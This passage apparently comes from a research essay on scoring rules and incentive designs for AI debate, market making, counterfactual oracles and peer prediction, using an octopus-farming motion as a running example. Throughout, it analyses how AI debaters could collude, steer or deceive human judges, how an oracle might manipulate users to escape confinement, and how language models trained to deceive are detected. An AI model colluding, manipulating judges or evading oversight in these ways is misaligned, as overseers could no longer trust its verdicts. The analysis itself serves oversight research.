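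Hubinger replied that the adversary could quote the predictor's own answers to simpler questions. If the predictor is already right about each half of the list, the human only has to add two numbers. Shah objected that the human would then be trusting answers they couldn't verify, which might support each other in a circle. A predictor could use the false answer 2 + 5 = 8 to justify 8 − 5 = 2, and then use that to justify the first. Splitting a list always gives shorter lists, which rules out circles, but Shah doubted that most questions have an obvious simpler case. The octopus motion probably doesn't, since someone might defend a view about octopuses by pointing to a view about pigs, and vice versa.

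Shah also doubted that the predictions would settle, because an adversary earns nothing once the predictor is always right. In his example (with illustrative numbers), someone flips 1,000 coins and 530 land heads. Both models can see every coin, but the human sees only the ten that the adversary reveals, one per round. The human estimates the number of heads by counting the heads revealed and assuming that half of the unrevealed coins are heads.

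Ideally the predictor would predict 530 from the start and never change its answer, but then the adversary would get no reward. If the adversary reveals coins at random instead, the predictor can't predict which will come next. Each coin moves the human's estimate by half a head, so the adversary gets some reward every round. The human's final estimate is close to 500, and the predictor learns to predict about 500 even though it can determine that the answer is 530.

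The same could happen with a moral question. If hundreds of considerations bear on octopus farming and the panel has time for ten, an adversary may do best by choosing the ten unpredictably. The predictor would then learn how people respond to a random handful, which may be quite different from what they would think after hearing all the considerations.

Hubinger answered that a properly myopic adversary wouldn't behave like this. It would choose the best argument against the current predictor and ignore how its own habits shape what the predictor learns. When Shah asked how to train such an adversary, Hubinger said that some standard training methods at least don't discourage this kind of myopia, but that guaranteeing it would require further constraints on training. He acknowledged that nobody knew whether the constraints he had in mind would work. Shah's objection seems stronger, since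 Hubinger's answer depends on a property that no one has shown how to produce.

Even a stable prediction might be a bad guide, because Hubinger concedes that market making, like debate, could settle where false arguments convince the human more than true ones. He hopes to reduce the risk by letting the adversary question earlier versions of itself and inspect how they worked. If an argument contains a lie, the adversary can earn a further reward by exposing it and moving the human's belief back. Exposing lies helps less against a misleading comparison or an emotional image of a captive octopus, which may not contain any. The adversary might also persuade the human to ignore everything that comes afterwards.

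### Market making with language models

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, built a version of market making with language models. One copy of a model gave an answer, its reasoning and a probability, and another copy argued for changing that probability. The exchange ended after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of one another. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the first answer to the final one, in percentage points.

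| Models | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Everyday dilemmas (Scruples) | Commonsense morality (ETHICS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GPT models | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| 7 Qwen3 models | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.0 |
| 4 Llama 3 models | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.7 |

The results behind the averages varied widely between models. On the everyday dilemmas, the largest Qwen model gained 13 points, while the larger of OpenAI's two open models lost 3. On a set of questions about justice, all seven Qwen models improved, but seven of the nine GPT and Llama models got worse. Gho and colleagues found that medium-sized models tended to benefit most. They suggest that small models can't make good use of the arguments, while large ones have less room to improve. They also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although debate sometimes improved more over its own starting point.

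These results provide little evidence about whether market making would work as Hubinger intended. No human took part, so the model was revising its own answer rather than predicting anyone's final belief. Every question, including the moral ones, had two possible answers and an answer key. Gho and colleagues also assumed that both copies would act in good faith, and they acknowledge that an adversary rewarded for changing the probability might learn to deceive. Their stopping rule was also loose, because it would count probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.64 as settled even though the answer has changed from no to yes.

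Using the predictor on the octopus motion would also require people to supply the final beliefs it learns from. If the adversary had manipulated those people, an accurate predictor would forecast the manipulated belief. Market making removes the predictor's reward for persuading anyone, but it rewards the adversary for persuading people, whether its arguments are good or bad.

### When the opponents cooperate

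Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that debate gives an accurate signal only when both AIs try as hard as they can to win, and that AIs that are already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They want to start debate training while the models are still well behaved enough not to collude, and to make collusion unrewarding from then on.

Some rewards encourage collusion. In the earlier octopus example, with a reward for winning plus twice the forecast score, the two debaters' expected rewards added up to 4.04, but they would add up to 5.00 if the weaker side gave up. Debaters that took turns losing could both do well over many motions, and the judges would never hear a proper debate. Under the joint score, the debaters' rewards always add up to zero, so they can't increase the total by cooperating. The DeepMind rewards have the same advantage because they always add up to one, apart from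 penalties for length and formatting.

The DeepMind results suggest that setting one AI against another works, at least against mild cooperation. The standard instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and it often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Kenton and colleagues also instructed the models to do something close to colluding. With a weakened judge, they told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to defend wrong answers and attack right ones. Training overrode the solver's instructions, and its peak accuracy was about as high as in ordinary debate. The critic, however, kept inventing errors, and the judge kept accepting them. The researchers call this a relatively mild test because the misbehaviour came from a prompt rather than anything the models had learned.

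Copies of the same model may collude especially easily. The DeepMind solver and critic were one model, as were the two sides in the language-model version of market making. Using copies is convenient for designers and comes closer to satisfying Hudson's assumption that all forecasters have the same knowledge. But copies may be able to cooperate without exchanging messages. If each predicts that the other will reason the same way, both might adopt a rule such as "whoever starts behind gives up". They are also likely to share blind spots, so a misleading argument may go unchallenged because it misleads both copies.

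A zero-sum score also has to cover everyone involved. Suppose two debaters secretly arrange a one-sided debate that moves the panel from 0.6 to 0.8, while a third forecaster, expecting a fair contest, says 0.6. The debaters forecast 0.8 and gain 0.02 each, and the third forecaster loses 0.04. Coordination can also help honesty. When a decision-maker averages three or more forecasts, a single honest forecaster may be unable to correct a misleading average, but *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that the others can correct it and profit at the liar's expense if they act together.

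The joint score offers less protection if the AIs want something other than a high score. Two copies that both wanted the panel to condemn octopus farming could steer it towards that verdict, submit the same forecast and score zero each, as they would after an honest debate. Either could score higher by secretly breaking the agreement, but would have little reason to if it cared more about the verdict. Pairing models from different developers would make a silent agreement harder, though it wouldn't help if both wanted the same verdict.

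## Can forecasts be scored on judges the debater has not influenced?

The designs so far score forecasts on the votes of judges whom someone in the contest has tried to persuade. The simplest remedy is to use the votes of held-out judges, who vote on the same motion but whom the debater has no chance to influence. If a held-out judge votes yes with probability h, then h replaces q in the expected score.

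The debater's speeches can't change h, so it can raise its score only by bringing p closer to h. Suppose h is 0.6. A debater that pushes its own panel to 0.9 and forecasts 0.9 has an expected score of 0.67. If it forecast 0.6 instead, its expected score would be 0.76, regardless of how its own panel voted.

Held-out judges also fix the problem with rewarding debaters for both winning and forecasting. When the forecast score depends on h, a point of support adds the same amount to the debater's reward at every q, so the weaker side can't gain by giving up. The debater still tries to persuade its own panel, as in ordinary debate, but its forecast score gives it no extra reason to do so.

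### What should the held-out judges hear?

The designer has to decide what the held-out judges know when they vote. The table gives three options for the octopus motion, with invented values of h.

| Held-out judges | h | What an accurate forecast measures | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard no debate | 0.50 | First reactions to the motion | The effect of any argument or evidence |
| Heard other debaters | 0.60 | The verdict after a typical debate | The effect of anything only this debater would have said |
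| Deliberated alone for a week | 0.55 | What people conclude from their own thinking and reading | Whatever they needed someone else to point out |

Judges who heard no debate are the easiest to find, but they are the least useful for scoring forecasts. The designer could learn their verdicts from an opinion poll instead. Predicting them also gives the debater no reason to learn which arguments still look sound after a week's thought, and encouraging that was the main reason to ask for forecasts.

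Judges who heard other debaters give a verdict closer to the one a designer wants predicted. This requires no extra judges, because a designer can run two debates on the same motion and have each debater read the other debate and forecast that panel's vote. Like a weather forecaster, each debater then can't influence the outcome it is scored on predicting. But if the other debaters are copies of the same model, they may be steering their own panels, and an accurate forecast would include the effect of that steering. No copy raises its own forecast score through its speeches, but all the copies would score better if they all made their panels unanimous. A developer who compares whole groups of debaters and keeps the group with the best forecasts would reward this behavior. Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which rests on the same idea as swapping panels, and it failed in their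 simulated news service.

A week of private deliberation removes the advocates. However, most people won't spend a week thinking about octopuses unless someone pays them, and those who do will look things up, perhaps by asking an AI system. The designer could give the judges a neutral briefing, but whoever writes it can steer them.

A more basic problem with all three options is that they exclude the effect of sound arguments along with the effect of misleading anecdotes. Suppose the debater finds a sound argument that moves its own panel from 0.6 to 0.7. The designer would probably want to know about the 0.7, since those judges are better informed. But held-out judges who never hear the argument stay at 0.6, so a debater that forecasts 0.7 loses 0.01. The designer could give the held-out judges only the checkable facts from the speech, which would restore some of the sound argument's effect,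 though the choice of facts can also steer the judges.

### An oracle scored only when nobody reads its answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, found a way to pay an AI only for answers that influence nobody while still letting people use most of its answers. (This is the early work on oracle AIs mentioned at the start, and the second author's name also appears as O'Rorke.) They assume the worst about the oracle, namely that at least one of its possible answers would get its users to release it from confinement. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

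1. A user asks about something measurable, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle writes its answer.
3. A random draw decides whether anyone will read it. With a small probability nobody will, which they call an erasure.
4. Without an erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then does the user read the answer.
5. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule.

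The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is its honest prediction of what will happen if nobody reads it. It has no reason to manipulate readers, because nothing it writes can earn a reward once they read it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company made a fixed profit. If people saw it, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of whatever the network had predicted. For example, a company due to make 6 would make 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The network learned only from the predictions nobody saw, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on public predictions stayed above zero because those companies made 30% more than the network had predicted.

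That gap is sometimes welcome. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to become self-negating prophecies. An oracle can predict what harm will occur if nobody reads its warning, which helps readers who can prevent that harm.

### Withholding speeches at random

A designer can adapt the oracle to debate by withholding the debater's speech at random. The debater writes its speech and seals its forecast before a random draw decides whether the judges hear the speech. If they don't, their votes determine the forecast's score. If they do, the forecast earns nothing. Under this scheme, the debater should forecast the 0.6 expected without its speech, even if the speech would raise it to 0.9.

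If the debater's speech is withheld but the opponent still speaks, the judges hear a one-sided debate, and the forecast becomes a prediction of how well the opponent does unopposed. The opponent's rebuttals would also reveal much of what the debater said. The designer therefore has to withhold both sides, leaving the judges with no debate, or have another debater stand in. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against a similar substitution. After one oracle's answer is erased, the user mustn't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then predict a world in which people had read the second's answer.

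Random withholding has one advantage over recruiting a separate group of judges. Chance alone decides who hears the speech, so any systematic difference between the two groups' votes is the effect of the speech. The votes of judges who did not hear it estimate, on average, the undisturbed q, which cannot be observed on a panel the debater has addressed. The designer can then see that the debater moves panels from 0.6 to 0.9, but not whether it did so with good arguments.

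Scoring forecasts this way takes many votes. Suppose one debater forecasts 0.6 for panels whose true probability is 0.6, and another forecasts 0.7. Their expected scores differ by 0.01, and the designer needs about 384 independent votes cast with the speech withheld before the difference reaches twice its standard error. If the designer withholds 5% of speeches, that takes about 7,700 votes in all, each with a week's wait. During training nobody depends on the debates, so the designer could withhold half of the speeches and need only about 770 votes. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, the erasures happen only inside the model the system uses for planning. The designer would then not have to withhold any real speeches, but the forecasts would depend on how well that model predicts judges who heard nothing, and there would be no real votes from such judges to check it against.

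Speeches can also influence the withheld judges indirectly. People who heard last month's debate talk and post about it, and some of their friends sit on this month's panel. If the speeches move their own panels from 0.6 to 0.9 and a tenth of that shift carries over to later judges, h rises to 0.63 and an accurate forecast gains about 0.007. That is most of the 0.01 a debater gains by forecasting the panel correctly instead of guessing.

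Armstrong and O'Rourke's safeguards require each task to be a separate episode, so that the system doesn't act to increase its reward on later questions. A debater trained that way would have no reason to plan for later panels. But a developer who selects debaters on months of results would favour the ones whose speeches spread to later judges. In an experiment, new motions and judges from distant places would help to limit this influence. But once millions of people use the same AI system, it may be hard to find a judge it hasn't influenced.

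### Predicting another team's median

Held-out judges can't give the verdict of people who have heard every good argument, because nobody has heard them all. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to reward forecasts of outcomes that nobody will observe. They recruit forecasters with strong track records, divide them into two teams that don't communicate, and pay each forecaster according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. The method is related to peer prediction and Bayesian truth serum. For the octopus motion, both teams could estimate how a panel would vote after a year of study. Keeping the teams separate would prevent each forecaster from influencing the people she had to predict.

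The first of their two studies used questions whose answers would later be known, so that the researchers could check accuracy. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups with different chances of a $100 prize. They also recruited 17 "superforecasters", people who had been exceptionally accurate in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency.

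| Group | People | Who won the prizes | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | Five people drawn at random | −0.34 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | The five closest to the real outcomes | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | The five closest to the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | The five closest to the real outcomes | −0.87 |

Lower numbers are better, and zero is the control group's average error. The control median is below zero because a few very bad forecasts raise the average. People paid to match the superforecasters were about as accurate as people paid to match reality, and both groups were more accurate than the control group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range each person thought likely, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring.

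This is good evidence that people try to find the truth when a prize depends on matching better forecasters. It is weaker evidence about two teams that predict each other, because the superforecasters in this study were predicting reality and had no reason to care what the other participants thought.

The second study did use two teams, each with about a dozen top forecasters. Over two weeks in the summer of 2020, they estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how many would die under each of 13 policies. They worked alone for the first four days, then could see their own team's forecasts and message boards. The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. In both studies that tested the method, people therefore behaved roughly as its designers hoped.

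Agreement didn't guarantee accuracy, however. The pooled median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the forecast was about 110,000, and the country reported nearly 317,000 in the first nine months. The policy estimates can't be checked this way, because nobody can observe the deaths under a policy the country didn't adopt. Of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, seven admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs.

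### When honesty is an equilibrium

Paying people to match one another doesn't by itself give them a reason to be honest. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Each answer is an equilibrium, because anyone who deviates alone loses the prize.

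The careful answer is the only equilibrium if Anna always does the serious work and reports what she finds, the others know that someone like her is taking part, the prize is worth the effort, and everyone believes that serious work will lead them all to the same answer.

In practice forecasters may have reasons to deviate, and Karger and colleagues suggest precautions against each. One is to use large teams, which gives forecasters more reason to use private information. Suppose a forecaster has read an obscure article and thinks each member of the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it. A team of 50 would miss it only 0.5% of the time, so she should use it. But a team of five would miss it 59% of the time, and she would then do better to ignore it. An AI forecaster that had thought of a new argument about octopuses would face the same choice.

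Forecasters may also expect the other team to be biased. In the formal model, a forecaster cares about both the truth and matching the others, so she reports a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects them to say. If she thinks the year-long octopus panel would be at 0.6, expects the other team to say 0.8, and gives matching three times the weight of truth, she reports 0.75. The remedy is to recruit people whose records give others no reason to expect bias. AI forecasters could build such a record on panels that really vote, though it might not carry over to panels that study the motion for a year.

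These assumptions are least likely to hold when the forecasters are copies of one model. Karger and colleagues worry that friends on opposite teams might coordinate, and they recommend keeping team membership anonymous and adding more teams. But copies can give matching forecasts without knowing who is on the other team. If every copy tends to forecast 0.9, or 0.5 whenever a question is difficult, the teams' forecasts will match perfectly without reflecting anything about the panel. Using forecasters from different developers, and including some people, would make such agreement less likely.

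### A tournament that paid for both persuasion and prediction

Reciprocal scoring keeps the teams apart. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, paid people both to persuade other participants and to predict their forecasts. It is probably the closest human counterpart to an AI debater that argues and forecasts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chances of disasters such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and human extinction caused by AI. Over four stages, they made their own forecasts and then discussed them in teams.

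The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) explains that, beyond the incentives for accuracy, bonuses went to participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. In principle, a participant could have earned the second part of the bonus by persuading others to adopt their view, since that would make the others' forecasts easier to predict.

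That doesn't seem to have happened much. At the end, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, against 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active. In the journal version of the results, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially moved the other in four months. They suspect people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, particularly on long-range questions where they didn't expect to be proved wrong.

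The format may also have been to blame. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant said that feedback had taken more than a week and that a dozen mostly anonymous usernames never felt like a team. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated topics.

The tournament shows that paying people to persuade doesn't make them persuasive, but it is weak evidence that AI debaters would also fail to persuade, because its participants had already thought about the subject and were arguing with peers. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems moved ordinary participants' views by about 13 points in a single conversation.

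Predicting other people was hard too. Participants who were most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were about its long-run risks. Those who predicted others best gave lower estimates of every risk. This may be because less worried participants had better judgment, or because it is easier to predict a group when you hold a typical view. A designer who trusted the best predictors would have favoured the lower estimates without knowing which explanation was right.

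By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate on them. On average, individuals in both groups did no better than simple rules that predicted no change or extended existing trends. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, and experts gave 8.6%. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

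Accuracy on these questions was unrelated to people's views on long-run risk. The most accurate forecasters disagreed about extinction, so their track records could not show which extinction forecasts to trust. A designer may run into the same problem when using questions with known answers to choose forecasters for the octopus motion.

### Paying for explanations that help others

Persuasive rationales are worth paying for only if they persuade people of the right things. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed to pay for an explanation according to how much it improves other forecasters' accuracy. If a reader moves from a forecast of p to a forecast of p′ after reading the explanation, and the outcome is y, then

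payment = (p − y)² − (p′ − y)²

averaged over all the readers. This is the improvement in the reader's Brier score. Suppose an explanation moves a reader from 0.6 to 0.8. It earns 0.12 if the event happens and loses 0.28 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 0.8, the explanation earns 0.04 on average, and if the true probability was 0.6 all along, it loses 0.04. In the words of the proposal, "Rewards go to educators, not demagogues."

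The formula needs an outcome that the explanation can't influence. On a factual question, a misleading explanation moves readers away from the truth and loses its writer points. On the octopus motion, y is the judges' verdict, which the explanation can change if the judges read it. Suppose it moves the panel from 0.6 to 0.9, and a reader who had correctly forecast 0.6 changes to 0.9. The new forecast is accurate, so the explanation earns 0.3² = 0.09. If it had moved the panel and the reader to 0.8, it would have earned only 0.04. The payment now grows with the square of the shift, whether or not the explanation was any good.

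Hiding the explanation from the judges restores the original incentive. The writer then earns points by helping other forecasters understand a panel that none of them can influence. But the explanation would be about the judges, for instance that older ones tend to resist comparisons between octopuses and pets, and might not address whether farming octopuses is wrong.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call accountability to objective outcomes the backstop for this kind of tournament. They admit that when teams instead predict each other's views on policies nobody has tried, agreement may reflect shared misconceptions. Long-run questions pose a milder problem, because their answers arrive, but decades too late to pay anyone. In an octopus debate, the designer could still use the method for factual disputes, such as how many animals would die before harvest on a working farm, and pay debaters whose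 explanations improve other people's forecasts of the number. The judges would then have better facts, but would still have to decide for themselves how much the deaths matter.

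## Do peer prediction and Bayesian truth serum still work when respondents can be persuaded?

Reciprocal scoring is one of many methods that pay people for honest answers when nobody can check those answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25. The two best known are peer prediction and Bayesian truth serum, and both could be used on the octopus motion because neither needs an answer key. A designer could use either method to pay the judges for honest verdicts, or let the debater answer alongside them and pay it the same way. But both methods score each person's answer by other people's answers, so a participant that can change the others' answers can change its own score.

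### Scoring one answer against another

The simplest scheme pays two people whenever their answers match. Von Ahn and Dabbish used it in 2004 for a computer game in which two strangers labelled the same picture. Lehmann gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but does better to type "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species. The scheme rewards her for guessing the common answer and gives her no reason to share what she knows.

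In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed peer prediction for settings such as academic reviewing and online recommendations. Each rater reports only her own opinion. The system works out what that opinion implies about another rater's report and scores this forecast with a proper scoring rule. In an earlier version, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) scored each buyer's report by how well it predicted a later buyer's report.

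Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities about the public. Either 80% of people would conclude, after a week's thought, that farming octopuses is wrong, or only 40% would. Everyone knows these figures, but nobody knows which is true. The chance that a randomly chosen judge says yes is then 0.6. A judge who concludes that the farming is wrong can treat her own opinion as a small piece of evidence about the public, which raises the chance that another judge agrees with her to 2/3. A judge who concludes the opposite should put the chance of another judge saying yes at 1/2. The system therefore treats a yes as a forecast of 2/3 and a no as a forecast of 1/2, and gives each its Brier score. (The figures for this panel are invented, and the scores are arithmetic.)

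| Judge's answer | Score if the other judge says yes | Score if the other judge says no | Expected score if she believes yes | Expected score if she believes no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.889 | 0.556 | 0.778 | 0.722 |
| No | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

Each judge does best by answering honestly, provided the others do too. But the system requires knowing the 80% and 40% figures and how judges revise their beliefs. Lehmann thinks these assumptions are unlikely to hold in most real applications.

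### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, also published in 2004, gets the missing information from the respondents. Each judge gives her own answer and predicts what share of the panel will give each answer. Her score has two parts:

information score = ln(actual share who gave her answer ÷ average predicted share)

prediction score = x·ln(y/x) + (1 − x)·ln((1 − y)/(1 − x))

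Here x is the actual share of yes answers, y is the share she predicted, and the average in the first part is a geometric mean. The information score is positive when her answer is more common than people predicted. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. If the two parts have equal weight, the panel's scores add up to zero.

This rewards honesty because people who hold an opinion have reason to think it more common than others do. In the example, judges who believe yes predict 67% yes and judges who believe no predict 50% yes, so each side expects its own answer to be surprisingly common. On a large honest panel, a judge who believes yes has an expected information score of 0.05 if she says yes and −0.28 if she says no. A judge who believes no expects 0.11 if she says no and −0.19 if she says yes.

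The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that there are many respondents, because the system compares predictions with actual shares. A judge who predicts that one person in 16 will say yes can't be exactly right on a panel of five. (Peer prediction can work with three people, and later versions of the truth serum with two or three.)

The second assumption is a common prior, meaning that people would hold the same beliefs about the panel if they set aside their own opinions. Lehmann points to data in which respondents started from very different beliefs. On the octopus motion, a vegan activist and a fish farmer might disagree about what most people think even before considering their own opinions.

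The third assumption is that respondents don't influence one another's answers. Their answers may be correlated, but only because they respond to the same subject. With a persuasive debater, judges may also agree because they heard the same speech.

### What a debater gains by surprising the panel

Suppose the debater answers the motion along with a large panel. Everyone expects 50% to say yes, and without interference 50% would. The debater then persuades enough judges to raise the share to 70%. The table shows how the information score changes. (This is again arithmetic from Prelec's formula, and no experiment has measured it.)

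| Situation | Predicted yes | Actual yes | A yes earns | A no earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persuasion | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody foresees the persuasion | 50% | 70% | 0.34 | −0.51 |
| People foresee half of it | 60% | 70% | 0.15 | −0.29 |
| Everyone foresees all of it | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 |

If the debater quietly persuades the panel so that 70% answer yes, and answers yes itself, it earns ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34. Without the persuasion, a yes would have earned nothing. Because the debater knows what it has done, it can also predict 70% and lose nothing on the second part of the score, while the judges who predicted 50% each lose 0.08. The debater would have earned just as much by pushing the yes share down to 30% and answering no.

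As with the joint score for two forecasters, the reward depends on surprise, so it shrinks if the designer collects the predictions after the last speech. The judges would then have to estimate how much the speech had changed the other judges' views. That may be hard, since people in the chatbot experiment on moral judgments apparently hadn't noticed anyone was trying to influence them.

Even perfect foresight would remove only the debater's gain. The panel would still vote 70% yes, and the judges the debater persuaded would be answering honestly, because they now think the answer is yes. Peer prediction and Bayesian truth serum pay people to report their opinions, however they formed them.

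### When everyone gives the same answer

Honest reporting is usually not the only equilibrium. In the peer prediction example, if every judge says yes regardless of what she thinks, each earns 0.889, compared with an average of 0.767 on an honest panel. A judge who said no instead would earn only 0.75. If every judge says no, each earns 0.75, and a judge who said yes instead would earn 0.556. Economists call such equilibria uninformative, because nobody can tell from the answers what the judges believe.

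The truth serum has a similar problem. If everyone says yes and predicts that everyone will, they all score zero on both parts. When the two parts are weighted equally, an honest panel also averages zero. Lehmann cites several proofs that both methods have untruthful equilibria that score at least as high as honesty.

Judges who can't communicate may never reach such an equilibrium, but a debater can lead them there without changing anyone's mind about octopuses. In the example, a judge who privately believes no earns more by saying yes if she thinks the chance of another judge saying yes is above 7/12, or about 58%. The debater only has to convince her that most of the others will say yes, and a published forecast of 0.9 could do that. If she believes the forecast, the payment meant to keep her honest gives her a reason to hide her dissent, and hiding it makes the forecast more accurate.

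People can find these equilibria in practice. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which Gao and co-authors had online workers play a simple peer prediction game over many rounds and showed them the possible earnings. The workers soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more. Workers on a fixed wage told the truth more often. Lehmann cautions that the game made coordination easy and that honesty took no effort, so the fixed wage had an advantage it might lack on harder tasks. But an AI debater in training also plays many rounds and learns from its rewards, so the experiment is more relevant to AI systems than to a survey that people answer once.

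The evidence for the truth serum looks better. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who were asked hypothetically said they would donate 77% of their earnings, while people who had to pay gave 44%. A third group, who answered the hypothetical question under the truth serum, said 47%. However, most such studies don't explain the scoring to participants and only assure them that honesty will maximise their reward. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and argues that these studies test the assurance instead of the scoring rule. One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments left out the assurance and only showed people their scores. Participants claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on, so the scores themselves may have some effect.

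Assuring an AI debater that honesty scores best is unlikely to be enough if the debater is trained on the score, because it can learn from its results whether persuading the panel scores higher.

### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a method under which uninformative agreement pays nothing. It is a prediction market in which a later forecast, made with more information, takes the place of the missing answer:

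1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and states a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. When it closes, the last forecast serves as the answer.
4. The last k traders receive a flat fee.
5. Every earlier trader receives a payment for how much she improved on the forecast before hers, judged by the last one.

If the previous forecast was p₀, the trader says p and the last forecast is r, then

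payment = r·ln(p/p₀) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

A trader who repeats the previous forecast gets nothing. If all the traders repeat the same number, none of them earns anything beyond the flat fees, so they would do better in the honest equilibrium.

But the last trader has read the earlier forecasts, which gives the earlier traders a reason to mislead her. Suppose the market stands at 0.5. A trader who moves it to 0.6 earns 0.02 if it closes there. If she moves it to 0.9 and it closes there, she earns 0.37. Srinivasan and colleagues trace this incentive to the same convexity that rewards a debater for steering. A trader wants to match the last forecast, but she also wants that forecast to be as certain as possible.

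The assumption of conditional independence prevents this. It requires that, once the true answer is fixed, one trader's private evidence gives no clue to another's. Each later trader then brings fresh evidence, and enough of it will "wash out" a misleading early report. Because the last k traders are paid a flat fee, every trader whom the market scores has at least k traders after her.

Srinivasan and colleagues calculate how many later traders this takes. Suppose the market is about whether 80% or 40% of the public would condemn octopus farming, and each trader has privately learned one person's honest opinion. By their formula, 50 later traders are enough to keep a trader's expected value for the last forecast within one percentage point of her honest belief, whichever opinion she claims to have heard. Another 25 bring the gap below a tenth of a point. A designer who wanted an average of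 50 scored traders and 50 paid a flat fee would give the market a 1% chance of closing after each forecast.

In their model, a trader can influence the others only by stating a probability, but a debater can also make a speech. If it tells every later trader the same misleading anecdote, their evidence is no longer independent, and adding 50 more people who have heard the anecdote won't correct the error. The model also assumes the true answer stays fixed. If the market is forecasting the octopus panel's verdict and the debater moves the panel to 0.9, well-informed later traders will correctly say 0.9, and the debater will profit from having said it first.

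Srinivasan and colleagues discuss putting k trusted people at the end of the market, or settling each market by the forecasts in a separate one. Either would help with a persuasive debater only if the trusted people or the traders in the second market hadn't heard the debater, which raises the same difficulties as held-out judges. Separate markets also split the available information and give traders a reason to hedge towards what everyone already believed. The design is so far only theoretical, and Srinivasan and colleagues consider testing it with real forecasters the most important next step.

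### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate and often much smaller model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after reading another's. The participant whose answer the expert has read receives

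score = ln P(other answer, given this one) − ln P(other answer)

An answer therefore scores well if it makes the other answers easier to predict. If all the participants always give the same answer, the expert can predict it without help, so nobody scores anything. Qiu and colleagues prove that, when everyone shares a common prior, no other equilibrium gives a higher score than honest answering. With different priors, honest answering is still approximately an equilibrium if the pool of models is large and varied enough.

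In the training experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters first learned to deceive from 50,000 deceptive answers. It was then trained on 120,000 pairs to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This second step recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

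A weak expert also helped tell honest models from deceptive ones. AI judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the size of the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can work out much of the answer alone, whereas a weak one has to rely on what it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and earns a lower score.

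The results are less encouraging for moral questions. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical subjects, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Even the humanities questions had answer keys, which many moral questions lack. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' priors differ more outside science and mathematics.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, used a different score. One model answers questions, and three others, the discriminators, label each answer correct or incorrect. For each pair of discriminators, the system counts how often their labels agree and disagree, and calculates

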